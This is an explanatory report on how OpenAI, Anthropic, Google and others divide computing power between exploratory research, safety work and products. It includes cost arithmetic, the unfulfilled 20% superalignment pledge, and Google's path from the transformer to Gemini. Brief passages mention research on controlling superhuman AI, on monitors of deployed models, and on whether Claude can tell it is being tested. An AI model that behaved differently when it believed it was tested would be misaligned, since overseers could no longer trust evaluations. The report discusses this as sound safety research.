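Outsiders know more about how OpenAI allocates compute than about how any other large lab does, mostly because some of its staff have complained about it. Researchers there apply to senior executives for compute credits, as they do at other large technology companies, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a reprint of a *Financial Times* report. Kahn (2024) adds in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassesses these budgets every quarter, and that a team with a new project can ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews.

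Suppose a researcher thinks a different training method would let a model learn as much from half the data. The proposal would explain the idea, how to measure the effect and how many chips the test needs. A first test might train one small model with the new method and another without it, then compare them. If that took 64 chips for a week, it would cost roughly $21,500 at $2 per chip-hour, about the going rate for Nvidia's H100 when Epoch AI made its estimates for 2024.

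If the method helps, the team repeats the comparison with larger models, because many improvements shrink or disappear as models grow. Using 1,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $1.4 million, so the project has to compete with others for a share of the quarterly budget. Engineers also have to test the method alongside the other changes planned for the next model, since two good ideas can interfere with each other. Labs often call these tests "derisking runs".

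The last step is inclusion in the main training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months. Those in charge of a run that size have good reason to be cautious, because a fault they find halfway through could waste months of work.

A lab can cancel a project at any of these steps, and often should. Approving a project but giving it too little compute to produce a clear answer is more wasteful than cancelling it. Some effects appear only in large models, so a failure in a small one may be weak evidence against an idea. People close to OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that researchers who weren't working on language models often got too little compute to validate their ideas, if they got any. At Bell Labs, Shockley's first amplifier design failed its early tests, but his group had time to find out why, and that work led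 to the transistor.

### Why a promising project can lose to paying customers

Suppose a lab can use a set of chips either to serve customers, which would bring in $15 million, or for a research project with a 2% chance of a $1 billion gain. The project is worth 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million, on average. A lab that makes many such bets should choose the research, even though 98% of them will fail.

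The choice changes if the gain takes three years to arrive. Money now is worth more than money later, because the lab could invest it in the meantime and the project's backers want compensation for waiting. At a discount rate of 15% a year, the project is worth $20 million ÷ 1.15³, or about $13 million, so customers get the chips. With these numbers, the project is worth less than serving customers if the wait is longer than about two years.

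The calculation is less exact than it looks. Research would again be the better choice if its chance of success were 2.3% rather than 2%, and nobody can estimate an untried idea's chances that precisely. The $15 million is much easier to forecast because the lab already has the customers. March's argument about exploration applies here, since managers who trust the more predictable figure will tend to favour customers even when research is the better choice.

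A small first test can make the project worthwhile. Suppose the test uses a tenth of the chips, costs $1.5 million in lost revenue, and rules out 80% of such projects without rejecting any that would have worked. The lab then needs the other nine-tenths only 20% of the time, so the average cost falls to 1.5 + 0.2 × 13.5, or $4.2 million. The project is now worth about $9 million more than it costs, even after a three-year wait. Drug investors limit their losses in a similar way. But an idea that works only in a very large model can't be tested cheaply first, so it is at a disadvantage however good it is.

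These calculations leave out some benefits of both research and serving customers. Research helps a lab recruit staff and understand other people's work, while a customer who can't get enough compute may leave for a competitor and not come back. A lab's measure of success can also bias the decision. Anthropic told investors that it was focused on improving its revenue per dollar of compute, which Forlini puts at a little over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. An experiment lowers that ratio as soon as it starts and can raise it only later, if at all.

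Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute had already risen to about $1.82 in the first half of 2026, from 50 cents a year earlier, calculated from figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that change came from a fourteenfold rise in revenue, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic cut its research.

### Epoch AI's estimates and how it made them

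Epoch AI based its 2024 figures for OpenAI, about $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference, on press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The accounts spread the cost of research over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion, then combined research with training because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished them. Had it assumed three years, the research and development total would have been $6 billion.

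The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI partly checked the totals against OpenAI's revenue, which was about $3.7 billion that year. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of roughly 50%, which is plausible.

Final training runs were harder to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price. Taking the low end of its range for all three gives about $130 million, and taking the high end gives about $1.2 billion. For most other models, it estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted that into money:

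**cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed achieved) × price of chip time**

Denain and Wu used the same conversion for MiniMax and Z.ai. A run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800 chip, at 25% of its top speed and $2 an hour, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. They allowed for about 15% to 35% of top speed in pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the run could plausibly cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to get a range for each company.

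The estimate of MiniMax's spending on final runs depends heavily on the uncertain cost of one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put that cost at $5 million to $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million, about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. If they leave out MiniMax's video models, the company's share for final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai. The 12% figure is slightly too low because they couldn't also remove the research behind the video models.

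Even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of $5 billion. It is therefore much more certain that final runs took a minority of OpenAI's spending on research compute than that they took about 10%. Their share of the arithmetic was probably larger than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a big training run does. During experiments, chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or restart failed jobs.

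Denain and Wu also considered whether companies that follow the leaders can skip some of the experiments. A follower can read papers, study released models or train on their output, so it should be able to put more of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax seems to fit, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since the share of its research compute that goes into final runs is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and the result for MiniMax depends heavily on Hailuo.

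Epoch AI has also compared research and inference spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for OpenAI come from its earlier estimate:

| | Period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
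| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies' figures come from their stock-market filings, while Anthropic's come from press reports of its near-final projections. Some doubt remains even with the filings, because Denain and Wu give almost the same research figure for MiniMax, $141 million, but for 12 months instead of nine. At least one of the periods is probably wrong.

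The research share in the last column depends partly on how many customers a lab has, so it isn't a reliable measure of scientific ambition. Z.ai ranks first mainly because it had few customers, with revenue of only $27 million in those six months. A successful product lowers the research share even when the lab spends more on research than before, as happened at OpenAI in 2025.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or around $1.70 per dollar spent on compute, a lower ratio than in the second quarter. Anthropic may have given more chips to research, or started paying for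 new capacity before it had customers to fill it, but the spending totals don't separate the two.

### What counts as research compute

Spending on research compute covers both exploratory research and the preparation of models that already have a launch date. OpenAI's 2024 figures give only a rough idea of the split. Final runs took around $500 million of its $5 billion research compute budget. If two-thirds of the remaining $4.5 billion went on preparing planned models, exploratory research got $1.5 billion, or 30% of the budget. If nine-tenths did, exploratory research got $450 million, or 9%. Both proportions are guesses, and the published figures give no reason to prefer either.

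The distinction between research and inference is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and the value of that use had recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. This is technically inference, because the agents run on finished models, but it serves research. A lab that counts it with customer traffic will understate the share of its computing power that goes to research.

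### The dispute over research at OpenAI

In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Anthropic was making progress with models that write code. Research had to wait, and press reports of Altman's memo said that OpenAI would also postpone some other products, including advertising.

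Ten current and former employees told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, which had started as a research preview to see how people would use it. Executives had turned down many requests for compute from researchers in other areas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One former senior employee said people outside the main projects felt like "a second-class citizen". Another thought competition left OpenAI little choice, because a company that wants the best model every quarter has to concentrate on what it already knows how to do.

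Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI in January 2026 turned the allocation of research resources into a public argument. Tworek, a vice-president of research, had been at the company for almost seven years and had led its work on reasoning models. He wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends. According to people close to him, he asked for more staff and computing power, OpenAI's leaders refused, and he reached a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

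People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. That makes the case weaker evidence that products crowded out research, because even a lab with no customers would have to choose between two senior scientists who wanted the same chips. But OpenAI's chatbot, which had 800 million users, was built on the design Pachocki preferred, so the company also had a commercial reason to favour it. An outsider can't tell how much scientific judgement and commercial interest each contributed to the refusal.

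In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek said the problem was wider than OpenAI. All the large labs, he said, were refining the same technology, the transformer, and selling products that hardly differed. They need to keep users and justify what they spend on chips. Research that crosses team boundaries is hard to arrange, and researchers on very high pay don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail. That fear can hold back research even when nobody refuses a request, because the researcher never makes one.

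Tworek also praised Anthropic for doing so well with less compute and a smaller team, which he attributed partly to focus. OpenAI's leaders said they wanted focus too. Tworek may think they focused on the wrong things, but any lab that concentrates its compute will disappoint someone who works on something else.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", and that researchers had started hundreds of projects themselves on questions "beyond any single product". He also argued that releasing models to users improved the science by giving researchers faster feedback.

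Chen's statement is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final training runs used a tenth of that half, as in 2024, the rest of research and development, including the preparation of new models, used 45% of all compute. Foundational research could be a majority only if Chen defined it very broadly, or if OpenAI's research share was larger than Epoch AI estimates. Hundreds of projects don't necessarily need much compute. For example, 300 projects using 0.02% each would use 6% in total.

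The employees' evidence is also limited, because people whose requests succeeded have less reason to call a journalist, and nearly all of those who spoke did so anonymously. But both they and Chen could be right if OpenAI spent more than ever on research while giving less to anything outside language models. On the available evidence, that is the most likely explanation. OpenAI could test it by publishing how much of its compute goes to work with no planned product, which Anthropic's proposal for measuring AI development would encourage.

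Two other departures were more about the content of research than about computing power. Tom Cunningham, the economist, had left in 2025 because he thought his team was moving from impartial research towards promoting the company. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic in January 2026. People familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" job of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT.

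Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher and a partner at Leonis Capital, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's advantage had moved from research to its users' habits, which competitors would find harder to copy. If she is right, cutting exploratory research would do OpenAI little harm for some time, but it would also leave the company with fewer people able to notice when the harm began.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

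OpenAI's video model Sora lost its computing power after it had become a product. OpenAI previewed the model in February 2024 and launched an app for it in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), but by January its downloads had dropped by 45%. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, with the app ending on 26 April and the API, through which other companies' software used the model, ending on 24 September.

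OpenAI seems to have decided quickly to drop Sora. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, points out that the company had published an update to Sora's content rules the day before. Seven weeks earlier, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, had hinted that ChatGPT would get Sora's video generation. Disney's agreement to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI also ended, before any money had changed hands.

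OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus as demand for compute grew. Altman said the company needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Heath's more immediate explanation is that staff were under great pressure to catch up with Anthropic in coding products. Making a video takes minutes and far more processing than writing text, so Sora used chips that OpenAI could otherwise have used for Codex, its coding tool.

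DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says Sora was losing about $1 million a day and had fallen to fewer than half a million daily users. Before announcing its exit, OpenAI moved Sora's processing capacity to a new model code-named Spud. The Sora team had proposed training another video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI, faced with the cost, gave up video generation altogether.

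OpenAI probably had reasons beyond the losses for closing Sora. At $1 million a day, the losses came to about $365 million a year, around 5% of what OpenAI had spent on compute in 2024 and a much smaller share of its spending by 2026. A promising product could have survived that, but Sora was losing users, needed another expensive training run to keep up, and already trailed several competitors in independent rankings. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes the closure as part of a turn towards business customers before a possible stock-market listing.

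OpenAI dropped Sora, a weak product, and gave its chips to a stronger one. Sora's researchers kept their jobs, at least at first, and went back to a longer-term problem, world simulation. This means training models to predict how physical surroundings change, with robotics as the eventual use. The decision therefore didn't simply put products ahead of research. How much compute the researchers got for world simulation isn't public.

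### The promise of 20% for superalignment

Safety research competes for the same chips, but its success may be an accident that doesn't happen, which brings in no revenue and can't be counted. A lab can avoid this problem by promising safety researchers a fixed share of computing power in advance. OpenAI tried that in July 2023, when it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

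Kahn interviewed six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget. When it asked for flex compute, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

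The promise was also vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. It covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept it and still left the team with a very small share of its total compute in later years. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, about the rate at which You says its spending has been growing, a team that received 20% of the 2023 amount every year would have had 6.7% of the total in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026. At 5% a year, its share in 2026 would have been below 0.2%.

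In December 2023 the team published experiments on whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system more capable than themselves. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most sources said the team's compute shortages got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. One source disagreed and said the shortages had existed from the start. Both could be true, since losing Sutskever would have made an existing shortage harder to fix.

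Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised testing models already in development more than theoretical methods for future ones.

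Testing a model before its release is useful safety work, but a product team needs the results by a launch date, so this testing competes for compute much more easily than superalignment did. The pledge was meant to protect research that had no launch date or product team waiting for it. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is fairly strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares, but six agreed on the main point, Leike supported part of it under his own name, and OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them.

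A better promise would have specified an amount of chip time for each quarter and let someone outside the research budget check it. In March 2026, OpenAI instead moved responsibility for safety from Altman to Mark Chen, Axios reported. This gave safety researchers a senior manager close to compute decisions, which the superalignment team had lacked after Sutskever left. But Chen also had to find chips for every other research project.

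### Anthropic's interpretability team

A safety team can lose its long-term research even if nobody refuses it compute. Anthropic has worked for years on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. At first it aimed to explain a model's internal mechanisms completely. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

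Lindsey's reasons were partly scientific. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods for translating its internal activity into readable text were working better. Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's deployed models are already built on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar change earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about that team's new approach, Neel Nanda said that an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested was an example of influential work.

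As at OpenAI, researchers moved from a distant goal to a nearer one, but the reasons Anthropic's team gave publicly had more to do with which methods worked than with sales. A deadline also makes sense for safety research if dangerous systems could arrive soon, because an explanation that comes after them could be worth almost nothing, whereas commercial discounting reduces a result's value with each year of delay.

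Years of work on the harder problem, with no deadline for results, helped Anthropic's team discover that translating internal activity into text was useful. The company's 18-month limit will make equally uncertain projects harder to get approved. Researchers who want a complete explanation may have to look for it at universities, using open-weight models and far less compute.

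## Moving a finding into an existing business: Google, Microsoft and Meta

A large company already has customers, engineers and computing power when one of its researchers finds something useful. It also has managers who want to protect existing products, as PARC's researchers learned at Xerox. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all reorganised their AI research to get findings into products faster, which has usually hurt research that had no product use yet.

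### Three ways to connect research with products

A company can keep its researchers in a separate lab that hands promising results to product teams. Bell Labs and PARC worked this way, and so did DeepMind for its first nine years inside Google. Researchers get time and freedom, but their results become products only if a product team wants them and can rework them. In 2016 DeepMind published WaveNet, a method for generating natural-sounding speech. The handover worked because Google's voice assistant already needed a better voice. The assistant began using WaveNet about a year later, once engineers had made it roughly 1,000 times faster.

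Researchers can also work inside product teams. They see users' problems directly and don't have to persuade another team to adopt their work, but they have little time for questions that no product team is asking.

A company can instead have a single unit do the research and build the product under one manager, as OpenAI does. Such a unit can move people and chips quickly, but the risk is that they will usually go to whichever product is behind schedule.

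### Google's hybrid research

For years Google mostly combined research and product work. Spector, Norvig and Petrov, who worked there, explained why in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (2012). The company wanted research to benefit users within a few years at most. Teams usually wrote production code, or something close to it, from the first day, and rarely built elaborate prototypes because these delayed the real service. Typically one team explored the idea, wrote the software and helped to run it, to avoid the handover from lab to product team that had gone badly at other companies.

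The arrangement also let a small research team use Google's data centres and test an idea on real users, which few universities could offer. Even a failed project therefore produced data for the next attempt.

Google divided work between researchers and engineers in several ways. Engineers who needed to split huge computations among many machines invented MapReduce, which became an influential research result. The research group built Google Translate and then ran it as a service. It also developed a way to recognise copies of audio and video, which YouTube's engineers turned into a feature. YouTube's engineers handed work on recommendations to the researchers because it needed more time than the engineers had.

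Spector and colleagues tried to divide long projects into short steps, each with a measurable result and perhaps some commercial value. They compared this to hill climbing, in which a walker who always steps upwards reaches the top of the nearest hill but never crosses a valley to a higher one. They admitted that their approach might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions, that it probably favoured incremental research, and that people absorbed in a product could miss new developments. To compensate, Google brought in visiting academics and funded a few radical projects, such as self-driving cars.

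In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, a blog post about the article, Welsh (2012) agreed that the method turned research into products quickly. But Welsh had helped review the article, and Google chose the examples in it. Those examples show that the hybrid approach could work, but not that it worked better than a separate lab.

### How the transformer reached Search and Translate

The transformer came out of this environment. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) credits Jakob Uszkoreit with the original proposal. Uszkoreit had earlier worked on finding translated documents on the web for Google Translate, one of the hybrid projects that Spector and colleagues described. The eight authors worked in Google Research and Google Brain, the company's main AI research group.

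Translation systems at the time mostly used recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network must process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine what "bank" means. A transformer compares "bank" with all the other words at once.

The model turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and combines them like this:

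**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V**

Multiplying the query for "bank" by another word's key gives that word a relevance score. Dividing each score by the square root of d, the length of the lists, stops the scores from becoming too large for training to work well. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If "river", "crossing" and "the" scored 3, 1 and 0, their shares would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The new representation of "bank" is the average of the words' values, weighted by these shares, so it depends mostly on "river".

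These comparisons don't depend on one another, so chips can do them all at the same time. This greatly reduced the computing resources needed for training. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several models, had scored 26.4 and used more than three times as much computation. The transformer took three and a half days to train on eight chips, or 672 chip-hours. Few managers would have refused a test that small, so the researchers never had to win the kind of argument over compute that Tworek lost at OpenAI.

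Google published the transformer and released code for it. Uszkoreit reported in August 2017 that it chose the right French pronouns in sentences that Google Translate got wrong. But the team still had to establish which parts of the transformer were worth using in a service. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Chen, Johnson and colleagues separated the benefits of the transformer's design from those of the training techniques that came with it. Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, who co-wrote the transformer paper, also worked on this study.

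Google found that most of the improvement came from the half of the transformer that reads the original sentence. The half that writes the translation was not significantly better than the older recurrent network and ran much more slowly. Google Translate therefore adopted only the reading half and kept a recurrent network for the writing, according to *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020). Translation scores rose by an average of five BLEU points across more than 100 languages, but only part of that gain came from the transformer, because Google had also improved the training data and made several other changes.

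In 2018 Google's researchers released BERT, a transformer that learns from the words on both sides of a gap in a text. A year later, Google announced in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that BERT would help with one in ten American searches in English. One example was a search about whether a Brazilian traveller to the United States needed a visa. Google had previously returned pages for Americans going to Brazil because it did not account for the word "to". Some of the new models needed so much computing power that Google had to use its own AI chips to serve search results for the first time.

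Going by Google's announcements, the transformer took a little over two years to reach Search and about three to reach Translate, which is reasonably fast for services of this size. Unlike a chatbot that could talk about anything, both services had a team waiting for a better model and an established way to measure improvement.

### Meena and LaMDA

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. They asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They needed the second question because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to everything else made sense 70% of the time.

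Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best existing chatbots tested. Neither measure covered whether a reply was true or harmful, so a fluent chatbot can score very well on both while inventing facts.

The largest version of its successor, LaMDA, had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many, and took almost 58 days to train on 1,024 of Google's chips. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) also measured the model's safety and its groundedness, the share of its factual claims that authoritative sources support. Making the model bigger improved its conversation much more than its safety or groundedness. The researchers then trained LaMDA on human ratings and taught it to look things up with a search tool. Both measures improved significantly but stayed below human levels.

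Google did not open Meena to the public. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, more than three years after the Meena paper.

### Why Google held its chatbots back

The LaMDA paper is good evidence that Google had real doubts about quality. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused when Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who worked on the company's chatbots, asked to make them more widely available. In at least one case, the executives said the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. ChatGPT also invented facts, but people used it in enormous numbers. Google seems to have judged the faults correctly but underestimated how many people would put up with them.

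A mistake could also do more damage to Google than to a startup, because people use Google to check facts. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to be more careful than a small startup because of the risk to its reputation, according to CNBC. Two months later, an advertisement for Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's new AI search engine, but Google's caution was reasonable.

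Cost is a weaker explanation. A chatbot's reply needs far more computation than an ordinary search, and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in early 2023 that it probably cost ten times as much. The basic version of LaMDA also wrote 16 possible replies and kept only the best one. If each exchange cost two cents, Google would spend $36.5 billion a year to answer five billion searches a day this way. But a trial in which a million people sent ten messages a day would cost only $73 million a year. Cost could therefore have kept LaMDA out of Search without preventing a public trial.

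The threat to search advertising is harder to assess. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside its search results, and someone who gets a complete answer may not click on anything. Arrow argued that a monopoly gains less from an invention that replaces its own profits. This gives Google a motive to hold back, but it isn't evidence of what its executives decided. The argument also applies only while no competitor is likely to launch something similar. Once one does, the company may lose the old profits whether it launches or not. Google moved quickly after ChatGPT appeared, which fits this argument and the other explanations equally well.

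Doubts about quality and worries about reputation are the explanations with the most direct evidence, and they reinforce each other, because the same error did more damage to Google than to OpenAI. How Google organised research may also have contributed. Spector and colleagues had described small teams putting new systems in front of users quickly. That is much easier with a better translation model than with a new kind of product, for which nobody at Google yet had customers or a sales target.

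### The authors leave and Google combines its labs

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by the end of 2023. Several founded AI companies, including Aidan Gomez's Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Llion Jones's Sakana AI in Tokyo. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Researchers leave large companies for many reasons, and Illia Polosukhin left in 2017, too early to judge whether Google had wasted the finding. Shazeer is the clearest example of a researcher who left because the company would not launch a product. He and De Freitas left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which offered the public the kind of chatbot they had wanted Google to release.

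It also proved expensive. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

By then Google had reorganised the work. Until 2023 Google Brain and DeepMind had both developed large models, with separate managers and separate claims on Google's chips. In April that year Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, announced in *Google DeepMind* that the two groups would merge. Pichai said a single team backed by Google's computing resources would make progress much faster. Hassabis would run it, and Dean would become chief scientist. In a separate message published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis asked for more speed and simpler decision-making. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing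 catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, saw the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind.

A year later, some Google Research teams were still training their own large models. In April 2024 Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving them all into Google DeepMind. The move put the work that needed the most compute in one place and gave each product group a single point of contact for models. Google Research kept quantum computing, algorithms and applied science. Pichai also moved responsible AI researchers closer to the teams building models.

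The merged lab caught up for a while. Gemini 3 was good enough that Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in late 2025. Brain and DeepMind would probably have found it harder to train models of that size separately, because they would have been competing for the same chips. But Google gave up some independence between its labs. Before 2023, DeepMind might have tried an idea that Brain's managers had rejected.

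### AlphaFold and its company

AlphaFold began as the kind of project that a separate lab does well. DeepMind started it in 2018 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem that had been open for decades. CASP, a regular competition, provided a fair test because teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's second version won by a wide margin in 2020. DeepMind later published more than 200 million predictions in a free database.

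Google had no obvious use for protein structures in its own products. In 2021 Alphabet created Isomorphic Labs, a separate company, to use the technology to discover drugs. It has signed contracts with Eli Lilly and Novartis, which already know how to run clinical trials and sell medicines. A team inside Google would have struggled to compete with Search or Gemini for resources over the decade that a drug can take to develop. Documentum was also separate from Xerox, but Alphabet controls Isomorphic and Hassabis leads it.

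Isomorphic's commercial results are still uncertain. No regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug, according to *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, a sceptical article by a drug-discovery scientist (Pearlman, 2026). Pearlman accepts that such drugs pass phase I safety trials unusually often, but says they do no better than other drugs in phase II. Knowing a protein's shape solves only a small part of drug discovery, because much of human biology remains poorly understood.

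In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, says most of the original paper's authors had moved to other teams over the previous year. Some joined projects built around Gemini, some moved to work on enzymes, fusion or genomes, and others went to Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter of the paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, DeepMind said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, which makes the change look more gradual.

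Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, confirmed that its strategy had changed. For nine years DeepMind had organised teams around great scientific problems, each with a clear goal. It now focuses on Gemini-based systems that can help with many kinds of research and eventually automate parts of it.

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised that DeepMind had moved on, because AlphaFold had largely done what the company set out to do. The database and prediction service are still available, and scientists elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work. Ending a successful project is also different from withdrawing resources from an unfinished one. But Moult says related problems remain unsolved, such as how proteins change shape as they work. More importantly, a proposal like AlphaFold's would now have to compete with Gemini for staff. Before leaving Google,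 John Jumper, Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate, had moved to a team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in writing code.

### Google's departures in 2026

Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was going to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went with him. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shazeer left for OpenAI in the same week. He had stayed at Google for less than two years after the Character.AI deal.

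Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind on 5 August. He and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would chair the lab, become Alphabet's chief scientist and continue to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, so he now manages both research and a product with more than 950 million monthly users. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

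Dean's departure to found Discovery Loop became public the same day. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) names three colleagues who joined him: Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had worked on both Meena and LaMDA. Dean told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company could make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. Google told Axios that his move and Hassabis's were unconnected.

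People disagree about what the changes meant. The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of press comment, includes CNBC's view that Google was turning from ambitious long-term projects towards making money from AI. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that little had changed, because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. Both are probably right, because Google had been moving research towards Gemini since 2023 and the August announcement made the existing arrangement official.

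The departures don't prove that combining research and products drives scientists away, because rivals were also offering a great deal of money and investors were eager to fund new labs. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees said they had resigned over Google's agreement to let the US military use its technology. The combined lab has also been slow at times. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule in August, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. Google has since released Gemini 4.

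### Microsoft's AI Frontiers group

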